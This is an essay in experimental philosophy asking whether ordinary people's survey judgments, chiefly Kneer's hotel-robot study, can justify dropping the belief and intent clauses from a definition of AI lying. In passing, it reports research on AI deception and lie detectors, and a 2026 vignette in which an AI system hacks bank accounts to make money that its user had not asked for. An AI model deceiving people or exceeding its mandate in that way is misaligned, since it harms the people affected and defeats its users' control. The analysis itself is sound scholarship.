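# What ordinary people's judgments about machine lying can show about how AI lying should be defined

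## How could a survey answer bear on the definition of AI lying?

Experimental philosophers use surveys to find out how people with no training in philosophy apply words such as "know", "intend" and "lie". In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply "lie" to a robot. His participants read about a robot that staffs the reception desk of a London hotel. A guest asks to see the manager. The robot thinks that she is in her office and does not want visitors, and it tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. She is in fact in her office. Kneer found that 92% of participants said the robot had lied, the same share as for a human receptionist in the same story.

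That answer is a problem for the usual philosophical account of lying, which requires a liar to believe one thing, say another and want the hearer to believe what the liar says. Many philosophers and computer scientists doubt that present machines believe or want anything. Perhaps the 92% were speaking loosely, or took the robot for more of a person than it is. Or perhaps the usual account has always required too much, and the case of machines exposes this. The definition also matters outside philosophy. Engineers who build lie detectors for AI need to know which statements count as lies. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on developing and governing AI that does not lie, points out that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend partly on an intention to deceive, so it is unclear how they apply when a machine produces the falsehood.

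### The standard definition

The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) restates it, a person lies when they make a statement, address it to another person, believe it to be false, and intend that other person to believe it is true.

- **Statement.** A man who walks about in a police uniform without being a police officer may fool the whole street, but he has stated nothing, so he has not lied.
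- **Belief.** George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none. George has not lied if he believed what he said.
- **Addressee.** Two criminals who suspect that the FBI is listening to their call agree aloud on a false pick-up time. They are trying to deceive the agents, but they are not lying to them, because they are talking to each other.
- **Intent.** A novelist writes down hundreds of things she believes false. She does not intend her readers to believe them, and so she is not lying.

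The standard definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied by the standard definition, even though he accidentally told the truth. Some philosophers disagree and require the statement to be false, as the Oxford English Dictionary did in 1989.

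Philosophers disputed the intent clause long before anyone asked about robots. The encyclopedia describes a witness who testifies falsely for fear of the defendant, without intending that anyone in the courtroom believe him. Many writers say that he lies. The belief clause has held up better. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, most people in the debate accept that a liar asserts something she disbelieves. They mainly leave open whether disbelieving something means taking it to be false or merely not taking it to be true. A minority would count any statement made in order to deceive as a lie, including a true one that the speaker believes. The writers who reject one clause keep the other, and hardly anyone rejects both. One exception is Smith, quoted in the encyclopedia, who defines lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive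 them of true information. This definition mentions neither intent nor belief, and it makes it possible to lie by keeping quiet.

### Why the two clauses make trouble for machines

If an AI system has no beliefs, there is nothing it believes to be false, so none of its sentences can meet the belief clause. If it has beliefs of a sort but no intentions, its sentences cannot meet the intent clause. Either way, the system would not be lying even if it invented every citation in a legal brief.

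Some people accept that AI cannot lie. James Hendler, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, defines lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and reasons that an AI system cannot lie because it has no intentions. He adds that the question depends on one's definition of lying and has nothing to do with the model. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, but mainly from an argument about truth. It argues that ChatGPT "trivially" cannot lie because the only notion of truth it could have is whatever occurs most often in its data. On this view, ChatGPT can mislead people but cannot decide to.

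Both arguments depend on a premise about machine minds that other philosophers reject. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reviews the main philosophical theories of representation and action and concludes that the challenges to language models having beliefs and desires fail. If that is right, and if the models also have intentions, a chatbot might satisfy the standard definition of lying as it stands. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have these mental states. It also mentions doubt about whether such models can make statements or assertions at all.

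This doubt matters because some accounts of what a statement is already require belief and intent. On one common account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, to make a statement is to utter an expression that one believes has a certain standard use, intending the hearer to believe that one meant to use it that way. A machine without a mind cannot do that, so removing the belief and intent clauses from the definition of lying would not by itself make it possible for such a machine to lie. It still could not make a statement, which the definition also requires. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only within a kind of make-believe. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that a chatbot's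 sentence can have its ordinary meaning, and be true or false, without any mind behind it. They say they are not assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act or means anything itself. Anyone who wants to show that mindless machines can lie needs at least this claim about meaning, as well as an account of assertion.

Replacing belief and intent with some other starting point does not help either. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an honest act as one that gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. The paper concludes that, because trust is more than reliance, honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

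### What the definition is for

Whether the hotel answers count against a definition depends on what the person who proposed it was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition, three of which matter here.

A descriptive definition aims to capture what people already mean by a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. Thomas Carson, one of the philosophers who would drop the intent clause, argued in a 2006 passage that Viebahn quotes that a definition of lying should agree with what ordinary speakers count as a lie. His reasons were that lying is an everyday concept, that moral questions about it come up in everyday life, and that anyone who wants to revise the concept bears the burden of proof.

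An explication keeps some central uses of a word and changes others for a purpose. For example, a regulator might propose to call any falsehood a lie if the company behind the chatbot could have caught it cheaply. A good objection would be that the proposal applies to the wrong companies, or that it is no longer connected to what made lying worth regulating. It would be weaker to object that people do not use the word this way, because the regulator already knows that.

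A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning without any commitment to earlier use. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, gives an AI judge a definition of this kind, telling it to count as a lie any statement that the assistant believes false when making it. Honest errors do not count, and evasions count only if they assert something the assistant believes false. A true statement counts if the assistant believed it false. The definition requires this belief but not an intent to deceive. If a survey found that most people use "lie" differently, the judge's scores would be no less accurate as measurements of what the researchers chose to measure, but a reader who saw only the word "lie" might well misunderstand them.

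All three kinds of definition take the same form ("a lie is..."), so it is easy to mistake evidence against one for a refutation of another. Some experimental philosophers are careful to avoid this mistake. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, say that their survey data bear only on definitions meant to capture the folk concept of lying, the concept that guides ordinary speakers.

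### From the hotel lobby to a definition

Lay judgments are the answers ordinary speakers give to questions like Kneer's. Someone who wanted to use them to remove both troublesome clauses would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. People call some machine falsehoods lies.
2. They do so without attributing belief or intent to the machine.
3. They speak literally.
4. They are not mistaken about the machine.
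5. Competent literal use of a word reveals what the concept behind it requires.
6. A definition of AI lying should match that concept.

Therefore the belief clause and the intent clause are inessential to AI lying.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no published author seems to defend all of it. Kneer supplies the data for step 1 but draws a different conclusion. Most of his participants also said that the robot intended to deceive the guest, and he concludes that intentions to deceive matter for lying and that people are willing to ascribe them to robots. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, maintains that such behaviour can be meaningfully identified even if the systems strictly speaking have no beliefs or goals. However, it focuses on the risks from systems that learn to deceive, and it does not appeal to what the public would say. The closest parallel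 is an argument about meaning. As Stone and Stojnić report, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever endorse the intuition that a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning, and argue that the philosophy of language needs a thorough rethink to accommodate it. They too reason from what users find obvious to a revised theory, but their argument falls far short of showing that anybody lied.

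The conclusion that the clause is "inessential" means only that something can be a lie without satisfying it. A single genuine case would show this, even if belief is the best guide to whether a human being has lied.

Step 1 is the least controversial, but its scope is limited. Kneer's story describes an advanced robot that can make its own decisions, has a human name and stands at a desk. People might not say the same of a chatbot that makes up a reference.

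Kneer's findings about intent cast doubt on step 2, and so does the fact that his story tells readers outright what the robot thinks. If people who call the robot a liar also credit it with a belief and an intention, their answers give no reason to drop either of the two clauses from the standard definition. They may be right about the robot, in which case it meets the definition and is no counterexample, or they may be wrong, in which case they have applied the definition correctly to a robot they have misunderstood.

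A defender might answer that people don't mean such talk of robot minds literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, reports the claim that a person may attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has beliefs. This would partly rescue step 2 but put step 3 at risk. If "the robot intended to deceive the guest" is a manner of speaking, then "the robot lied", said by the same person a moment earlier, may be one too. People likewise say that a test "found" something without supposing that the test was looking for it. Mallory's make-believe raises the same problem if it extends to what people say about chatbots. The defender needs people to speak literally when they say that a robot lied but not when they describe its mind, and it is not obvious why they would.

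People who suspect projection, the habit of attributing a human mind to anything with humanlike cues, will deny step 4. Their usual example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. Stone and Stojnić recount that it turned users' sentences into follow-up questions by simple pattern matching, and that users felt they were talking with a sympathetic listener. If people can mistake pattern matching for sympathy, they can presumably also mistake a machine's false sentence for a lie.

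The last two steps would be open to doubt even if the survey results had been perfect. Some working philosophers support step 5. Arico and Fallis, for example, put disputed counterexamples to ordinary speakers to settle whether they were lies. But Viebahn allows that ordinary intuitions may turn out to be inconsistent, in which case theorists have to choose among them, and Wiegmann and colleagues accept that theoretical considerations might override survey findings. People may also say "the robot lied" mostly to blame the robot or warn the next guest, in which case their answers carry little information about what lying is.

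Someone offering an explication or a stipulation need not accept step 6, and even among philosophers of human lying, Viebahn lists two dissenters, Marta Dynel and Daniel Harris. The best support for the step is Carson's burden of proof. But Carson was writing about people, and his reason applies to machines only to the extent that moral questions about machine lying also come up in everyday life. Kneer's participants blamed the robot about as much as they blamed the human receptionist, which is some evidence that such questions do come up.

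## What have people said when asked whether a machine lied?

Very few researchers have asked people this question. Most of the evidence comes from the hotel story in *Can a Robot Lie?*, so it helps to know how that experiment worked before relying on its 92% figure.

### The hotel experiment

Kneer registered his plan in advance and recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. He dropped anyone who was not a native English speaker, failed an attention check, got a comprehension question wrong or spent less than ten seconds on the main task. That left 333 people, with an average age of 42.

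Each of them read one of four versions of the story. In all four, the receptionist, Ken, tells the guest that the manager is out, although he thinks that she is in her office. In two versions Ken is an experienced employee who has worked at the hotel for several years. In the other two he is "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence, which can take its own decision". The rest of Ken's description is the same, including the pronoun "he".

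The story has two endings. In one, the manager is in her office, so Ken has said something false. In the other, she has gone into town on errands without Ken knowing, so what he said is true by accident, like the statement made by Sartre's prisoner.

Participants then said whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, whether he actually deceived the guest, whether what he said was true or false, and how much blame he deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Every question except the one about blame allowed only two answers, and the true-or-false question served as the comprehension check.

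| Share answering yes | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Kneer prints the percentages for lying. He shows the other two rows only in a chart, so their figures here are approximate, calculated from his regression coefficients.

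### How alike were the human and the robot?

When Ken's statement was false, people gave nearly identical answers whether he was a human or a robot. Only about 15 of the 190 people who read that ending said he had not lied, and they were split almost evenly between the two versions.

When Ken's statement was accidentally true, most people still said that he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. For the human, the figure was 75%, close to an older result that Kneer cites, in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found in 1981 that 70% of their participants called a similar true statement a lie. The robot's figure was 11 points lower than the human's. Kneer correctly reports that this difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that people treated the two alike. With only about 70 people in each group, the result is compatible with no difference or with a difference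 of 25 points.

The human and the robot differed clearly in one respect. When the statement happened to be true, 97% said that the human intended to deceive the guest, against 78% for the robot. It is hard to say why, since Ken has the same thoughts in both endings and the reader learns nothing about Ken's intentions from the manager's trip into town. Kneer suggests that this difference probably explains why somewhat fewer people said the robot had lied, but he does not explain the difference itself.

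When the manager really was out, few readers thought the guest had been deceived. Most of the same readers still said that Ken had lied, so they did not think a lie has to deceive anyone. This was true for the robot as well as the human.

Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally in both endings, but they blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true, even though Ken had done nothing to deserve the better outcome. Kneer points out that equal blame is not the usual finding in research on robots. In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of four.

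The results for the true statement are harder to interpret because more of the people who read it were probably excluded. Of the 333 people whose answers Kneer analysed, 190 had read the false ending and only 143 the true one. If random assignment put about 200 people in each group, the exclusions removed around ten from the first and nearly sixty from the second. The most likely cause is the comprehension question, which excluded anyone who read the true ending and answered that Ken's statement was "false", even if they meant that Ken had believed it was false. So the 75% and 64% come from people who distinguished what Ken believed from what was true. Other readers might have answered differently, though this problem hardly affects the 92%.

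### What Kneer concludes

Kneer concludes that, in the context he explored, people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents just as they do to humans. He accepts that robots like Ken may not have intentions as demanding philosophical theories define them. But he thinks this matters little in practice, because people view, judge and interact with robots according to "folk theory of mind, not sophisticated technical accounts thereof". Folk theory of mind is the everyday habit of explaining what others do by what they think and want.

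This claim is about how people will treat robots, so it could be true even if people are wrong to think that robots have intentions. It goes somewhat beyond the data, because Kneer's participants judged a receptionist in a short text, and none of them had to decide whether to trust a robot again after it had misled them. Kneer calls for laboratory experiments with real deceptive robots, and for studies that use pictures of different robots to test whether people are more willing to say that a robot lied if it looks humanlike.

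Given the blame ratings, Kneer also worries that people who blame the robot may let off the humans who use it, for example in deceptive marketing or a political smear campaign. He reports that he and M. T. Stuart found this effect in other experiments. The effect would give lawmakers a reason to care about lay judgments even if those judgments were poor evidence about what lying is.

### One story about one imagined robot

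Everything above rests on a single story, in which Ken tells the kind of small untruth that receptionists tell to protect a busy manager. Nobody knows whether people would give the same answers about a robot that lied to sell a pension or to hide its own error. Kneer acknowledges in a note about another of his studies that context can matter a great deal. Participants in that study were willing to call a painting by an artificial agent art, but they were unwilling to say that the agent wanted to make a painting or believed that it was making one. If people attribute intentions to a machine in the receptionist story but not to one that paints, we can't assume that results from that story apply to machines in general.

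The description of the imaginary robot also favours the answer that it lied. Besides giving the robot thoughts and decisions of its own, the story mentions no programmer or hotel policy about what to tell guests, so nothing in the text supports saying that the robot only repeated what someone had set it up to say.

The answer format may have pushed in the same direction. Participants had to answer yes or no to "Did Ken lie?" and could not answer "in a sense" or "I'm not sure". *Does lying require objective falsity?*, a paper on human lying, reports a recent claim that such simple questions produce too many yeses because participants take up the speaker's perspective. From Ken's perspective, the manager is in her office, so his statement is false whatever has really happened. If the claim is right, it mainly casts doubt on the 75% and the 64%. It would cast little doubt on the 92%, since Ken's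 statement in that ending was false from every perspective.

All of the participants were native English speakers in the United States, so the results concern the English word "lie" as Americans use it.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Kneer asked for replications with other stories and other methods. No replication with adults appears to have come out since, and no study between 2022 and 2026 seems to have asked people directly whether a chatbot lied. Few specialists in lying have taken up the subject. Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, lists the ten chapters of a new volume on the experimental philosophy of lying. Their topics include fake news, gestures and perjury, but none of the titles mentions machines. Kneer's own chapter is about assertion and retraction, and his more recent work on AI is also about other topics. HERA's *NIHAI*, a page about a European research project on the norms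 of human–AI interaction, describes a preprint by Kneer and two co-authors about trust and responsibility.

The closest later study tested young children and had the opposite result. Peretti, Manzi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *Can a robot lie?*, compared how five- and six-year-olds judged lies and mistakes by a human and by NAO, a small humanoid robot. The children watched videos in which the human or the robot prepared a slice of bread and jam, a cockroach walked over it, and the speaker then told someone it was good to eat. The speaker had seen the cockroach in the lie version but not in the mistake version. The children were disinclined to say the robot had lied. They also found its behaviour more acceptable, because they could attribute it to whoever had programmed it.

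This doesn't refute Kneer, because children of that age are still learning to tell lies from mistakes, and these children had trouble recognising mistakes even when the speaker was human. They also had to work out from a video what the robot had noticed, whereas Kneer's adults read what Ken was thinking. But it does show that studies don't always find that people judge humans and robots alike. The children also thought somebody else was responsible for what the robot said, which Kneer's story gives adults little reason to think.

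### When people look behind the robot

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 adults about this directly in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, giving each person one of three stories.

- A robot assistant looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, and it tells her that he will be home soon.
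- A robot housekeeper cleans a holiday rental. It also records video while a guest named Alex is staying there, and Alex does not know this.
- A robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita to carry a couch. It has no feelings, but it complains that it will be sore tomorrow. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and gets another worker to help.

After asking about the robot, the researchers asked participants to explain whether they thought anyone else in the story had behaved deceptively. In the rental story, about 80% thought someone else had. Of 161 participants, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the programmer or creator, and 32 named nobody besides the robot. The paper's discussion puts the share who named someone else at 85%, which does not match its own counts.

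The other two stories produced the opposite pattern. Of the 169 people who read about Maria, 132 named nobody else, as did 123 of the 166 who read about the couch. Rosero and colleagues take this to mean that about three quarters of participants attributed the deception only to the robot.

That reading is too strong. In the story about Maria, only 93 people said the robot's behaviour was deceptive, while 38 said it was not and 38 were not sure. So at least 39 of the 132 people who named no other deceiver had not called the robot's behaviour deceptive either, and may well have thought that nobody in the story was deceiving anyone.

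Maria's robot, like Ken, knows one thing and says another, yet only 93 of 169 participants (55%) called its behaviour deceptive, while nearly all of Kneer's said that Ken had deceived the guest with his false statement. Several differences could explain this gap. Maria's robot was being kind, and on average participants approved of what it did. They could also answer "not sure", as more than a fifth did, while Kneer's participants did not have that option. "Deceptive" may also sound harsher than "deceive". None of the three stories had a version with a human carer, so the study cannot show whether people would have judged a nurse differently.

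People probably looked for someone else behind the deception in the rental story because a cleaning robot has no use for a video of a guest, while the owner of the house might. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people see the robot in such cases as a "vessel" for someone else's deception. They also acknowledge that each type of deception appeared in only one story and that the stories differed in other ways, so people's responses may simply reflect the fact that a rental house has an obvious owner.

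People who knew that a robot had a programmer did not always accuse the programmer. When the researchers asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour, some said that it was only a programmed machine. Among those who said this about the couch story, 62% still named no other deceiver. They may have thought that the programmer was not to blame, or that no one can deceive through a machine that cannot deceive, but their answers don't show which.

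### What ChatGPT users say

Kneer collected his data more than a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. His participants had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation with a guest. Many people have since used chatbots and noticed that some of the answers were made up.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. They use "banal deception" to mean false, inaccurate or misleading output that deceives people without the machine planning it. The term covers much that few people would call lying. The most common complaint was that answers were too simple (54% of users), followed by outdated information (47%) and factual errors (40%). Only 16% reported fabricated stories, which are probably the closest of these categories to a lie.

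Zhan and colleagues asked users who was responsible for misleading output. Half chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. Kneer's participants blamed the robot as much as the man, but they rated Ken's blame on its own, while people in the survey assigned responsibility among several parties. A person could therefore give Ken a 5 out of 7 for blame and still choose the designers in the survey without contradiction.

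When discussing responsibility, nine of the twelve interviewees stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. One of them, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Another, a solicitor, said that people could train a system to mislead on purpose and that such a system might count as deceptive, but he did not think ChatGPT was one. A civil servant, however, held ChatGPT responsible because it was what he had been dealing with.

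These remarks deserve some weight because they are the only ones in any of the studies from people talking about a machine they had actually used. But they are not a finding about the word "lie", because the survey had no question about whether ChatGPT had lied. It also included only people who reported having received deceptive answers, which excluded anyone who would not call a chatbot's mistakes deceptive. Twelve interviews from early 2024 are also weak evidence of what most users think now, after nearly three more years of using much more capable systems.

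The engineer and Kneer's participants may not disagree about lying. Kneer told the participants that Ken thought the manager was in her office. Nobody tells ChatGPT users what, if anything, the system took to be true when it invented a name or a reference, and they can reasonably guess that the cause was incompetence. If the engineer had read about Ken, he might have said that Ken lied.

More recent evidence suggests that people still blame machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not asked for. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the outcome (an average rating of 68, against 38 for the user). The story is about theft, not lying,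 and participants rated the user and the AI but not the developer, whom half of the ChatGPT users had held responsible. Like Ken, the AI also chose the harmful method by itself, and a fifth of participants mentioned its autonomy when explaining their ratings.

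## Do people call machines liars without attributing belief or intent?

Step 2 of the argument works only if some people call a machine a liar without attributing to it a belief that it spoke falsely or an intention to deceive. Only Kneer's experiment comes close to counting such people. Its results allow a rough count of those who call the machine a liar without attributing intent, but not of those who do so without attributing belief.

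### The story supplies the belief

Every version of the hotel story tells readers that Ken thinks the manager is in her office, and none of Kneer's five questions asked what Ken believed. No participant judged a robot that believed what it said, or one that had no view on the matter, so the 92% figure supports neither step 2, as far as belief is concerned, nor the belief clause. Participants could have answered that Ken lied whether they took "thinks" as a serious description of the robot or accepted it only for the sake of the story.

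Kneer admits that it "might irk some to ascribe belief to artificial agents", but he does not regard belief as the hard part. He thinks that machines can clearly hold information. If so, he argues, nothing stops a machine from also representing a particular claim as true or false, and this is enough for it to be untruthful. He may be right, but his argument about what machines can do doesn't show what people have in mind when they call a machine a liar, which is what step 2 is about.

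Coleman and Kay's 1981 experiment did test belief, but with human speakers. As Kneer reports, its eight conditions covered every combination of whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The speaker's belief that the statement was false was the strongest predictor of whether people called it a lie, and actual falsity was the weakest. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a machine as the speaker.

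### How many called the robot a liar but denied that it meant to deceive?

The story never states what Ken wants, so participants had to infer any intent themselves. About 85% saw an intention to deceive behind the robot's false statement, and about 83% saw one behind the human's. These shares are calculated from a regression table that models the chance of a "no" answer. For the robot that spoke falsely, the table gives −1.718, the natural logarithm of the odds of answering "no". The odds are therefore 0.179 to 1, and the share of "no" answers is 0.179 divided by 1.179, or 15.2%. For the human, the table adds 0.156 to −1.718, which raises the share to 17.3%.

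Step 2 depends on how many people said that the robot lied but denied that it intended to deceive. Kneer does not report this number, but his other figures put limits on it. His percentages fit only one plausible set of whole numbers. Of the 92 people who read about the robot's false statement, 85 said that it lied and 7 said that it did not. Fourteen of the 92 denied that it intended to deceive. Even if all 7 who said that it did not lie were among those 14, the other 7 must have said that it lied. At most, all 14 said so. Between 7.6% and 15.2% of the group therefore gave both answers.

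The same reasoning works for the other three groups.

| Version of the story | Readers | Said Ken lied | Denied intent | Gave both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, false statement | 92 | 85 | 14 | 7 to 14 |
| Human, false statement | 98 | 90 | 17 | 9 to 17 |
| Robot, accidentally true | 74 | 47 | 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Human, accidentally true | 69 | 52 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

All the counts in the table are calculated from Kneer's regressions. He does not report them himself, but they reproduce his published test statistics. He has posted the individual answers online, so anyone could replace each range with an exact number by cross-tabulating the first two questions.

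For the false statement, the human range is about 9% to 17%, slightly above the robot's. The answers about the robot are therefore no stronger evidence against the intent clause than the answers about the human receptionist. The groups are small, and the true share of people who deny the intention could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 8 points higher for the robot than for the human. But these answers don't suggest that people drop the intent clause when the speaker is a machine.

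Between 7 and 14 people said that the robot lied but denied that it meant to deceive, and it would matter what the exact number was. If it was 7, everyone who said that the robot didn't lie also denied that it meant to deceive, as one would expect if the two judgments go together. If it was 14, all 7 people who said that the robot didn't lie thought that it meant to deceive. If the two judgments were unrelated, the number would be about 13.

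An opponent of the intent clause could reply that even 7 is a lot. It is half of the people who denied that Ken intended to deceive, and none of them should have said that he lied if lying required that intention. This is probably the best argument against the clause that these data offer, but it depends on only a handful of people, some of whom may have been careless. In a note on the gap of about ten points between the two questions, Kneer suggests that these participants may have thought Ken did not care whether the guest believed him. He adds that more of them might have seen an intention to deceive if the story had made clearer what Ken stood to gain.

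Others may have heard Ken's reply as a polite formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nearly identical scene in which a servant, Igor, tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." Igor is lying if he wants the visitor to believe that his employer is out. By the standard definition, he isn't lying if he only wants to convey that this is a bad moment and expects the visitor to understand the phrase that way. This could explain why some participants said that Ken neither intended to deceive nor lied, but not why others said he had no intention to deceive and still called him a liar.

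The results for the accidentally true statement are more compatible with step 2. Up to 16 people may have called the robot a liar while denying that it meant to deceive, compared with at most 2 for the human. If most of those 16 did, judgments about the robot would be a new kind of evidence. But Kneer's explanation of why a smaller share of people said the robot lied suggests otherwise, because it only works if the people who denied the intention also tended to deny the lie. We can't tell from the published figures whether he is right.

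### Lying without caring whether anyone believes it

There is better evidence against the intent clause, but it comes from stories about humans. Suppose a customer asks a tired shop assistant whether there are more umbrellas in the storeroom. The assistant thinks there are, but says no to end the conversation sooner. He doesn't care whether the customer believes him.

Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), in *No need for an intention to deceive?*, call statements of this kind indifferent lies. In two experiments, they gave participants one of five scenarios and asked whether the statement was a lie, whether the speaker intended to deceive somebody, and how they judged the behaviour morally. Participants said that the indifferent lies were lies and that the speakers did not intend to deceive. They also thought lying was wrong whether or not the speaker intended to deceive.

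Philosophers had mostly argued against the intent clause with a different example, the bald-faced lie, which a speaker tells to people who already know the truth. In Kneer's version, Sally, a married woman, is having an affair with Sue, and the whole office knows it. Sally leaves the Christmas party with Sue, announcing that she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. It is hard to see whom she could hope to deceive. Yet when Rutschmann and Wiegmann tested bald-faced lies, participants widely attributed an intention to deceive to the speakers, so the example may not work against the standard definition. The indifferent lies avoided this problem because participants did not widely attribute that intention to the speakers.

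The philosopher Krstić objected in 2019 that an indifferent liar still deceives the other person intentionally, so the standard definition still holds. Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, agree that the speaker deceives intentionally but deny that this saves the definition, because people can do something intentionally without aiming to do it. For example, someone who mows the lawn at seven in the morning, knowing it will wake the neighbours, isn't mowing in order to wake them. Wiegmann and Rutschmann gave 268 participants a new story about an indifferent lie. Most said the speaker had deceived the other person intentionally, and most also denied that she had an intention to deceive.

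A defender of the standard definition could weaken the intent clause so that a liar only has to mislead someone knowingly. The definition would then cover indifferent lies again, but the defender would have to admit that the original clause was too strict. The wording of intent also affects how to read the hotel figures, because Kneer asked whether Ken "intended" to deceive the guest, which is close to the wording that people rejected for the indifferent liar. Some of the 14 who denied that the robot had this intention might have agreed that it deceived the guest intentionally. If so, even fewer than 7 to 14 people called the robot a liar while seeing no deliberate deception.

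The evidence about indifferent lies doesn't apply directly to chatbots, even though a system with no aims would be completely indifferent. The shop assistant believes that there are umbrellas in the storeroom. Indifferent lies like his satisfy the belief clause, so they aren't evidence against it. He also could have cared about misleading a customer and didn't, which may be part of why people hold the lie against him. Participants might judge a machine that is incapable of caring quite differently.

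### How much a speaker's aim matters

Other experiments make the intent clause look more important. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) describes teachers who knowingly teach something false. One teacher, John, tells primary school children at a summer camp that electrons travel around the nucleus in circular orbits, which he knows is false. In one version he does this because a better model would only confuse the children, and in the other because he wants to deceive them about what atoms are like.

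When John wanted to deceive the children, 70% of participants agreed that he was lying, compared with 32% when he wanted to help them. Three more stories gave similar results: 78% versus 43% for a lesson on evolution, 90% versus 57% for the solar system, and 78% versus 37% for Newton's laws. Agreement was 33 to 41 points higher when the teacher wanted to deceive, even though the teacher's belief was the same in both versions of each story. A definition based only on belief would count both versions as lies.

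However, these results do not show that people accept the intent clause. Depending on the story, between 32% and 57% of participants accused a well-meaning teacher of lying, which would be surprising if lying strictly required an aim to deceive. The well-meaning John may also have the intention that the standard definition describes, since he may well want the children to believe in circular orbits until they are old enough for a better account. Gaszczyk and Krogulska acknowledge that he would be lying in both versions on some definitions with an intent clause. Participants may also have been partly judging whether he was a good teacher.

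Gaszczyk and Krogulska also ran an experiment with a third version that left out the teacher's aim. Participants rated this teacher about the same as the one who meant well. They seem to have assumed that teachers simplify for good reasons unless told otherwise. Readers of the hotel story may have similarly assumed the aim a receptionist would normally have in that situation, which is to get rid of the guest. Nobody has measured what aim, if any, people attribute to a chatbot that invents a reference.

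### The missing experiment

A better test of step 2 would keep the hotel, the guest and the false statement, so that the manager is always in her office when Ken says that she is not in the hotel. Researchers would then vary three things:

- **The speaker.** Ken is a human or a machine.
- **Ken's information.** The staff log shows that the manager is in, shows by mistake that she is out, or has no entry for her. Ken therefore has reason to think the statement false, has reason to think it true, or has nothing to go on.
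- **Ken's aim.** Ken wants to leave the guest with a false impression, or it makes no difference to Ken what the guest believes.

Using a log avoids the word "thinks", which would supply the belief that, according to step 2, participants can do without. Every version has to be explicit about the aim, because readers will otherwise fill it in, as they did for the teachers. The version without an aim should also make Ken indifferent, not kind, because participants' judgments could otherwise reflect approval of Ken's motives rather than the absence of an intention to deceive.

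Ken can have reason to think the statement true and still want to mislead the guest. This combination sounds contradictory, but people often mislead each other with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a story in which John asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. In the hotel, the log might show that the manager has stepped out for ten minutes, and Ken might say that she is not in the hotel, hoping the guest will give up for the day.

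#### Asking each participant about Ken's mind

Even with all this in the story, researchers would have to ask every participant what Ken believed and what he was trying to do, because people do not always accept what they read in a story. Gaszczyk and Krogulska wrote in their stories that the teachers knew the explanations were false, but in the first experiment about a third of the people who read about the well-meaning teachers failed a check on whether the teacher knew this. Excluding these participants made little difference to the main results there, but it could make a large difference in a study about belief.

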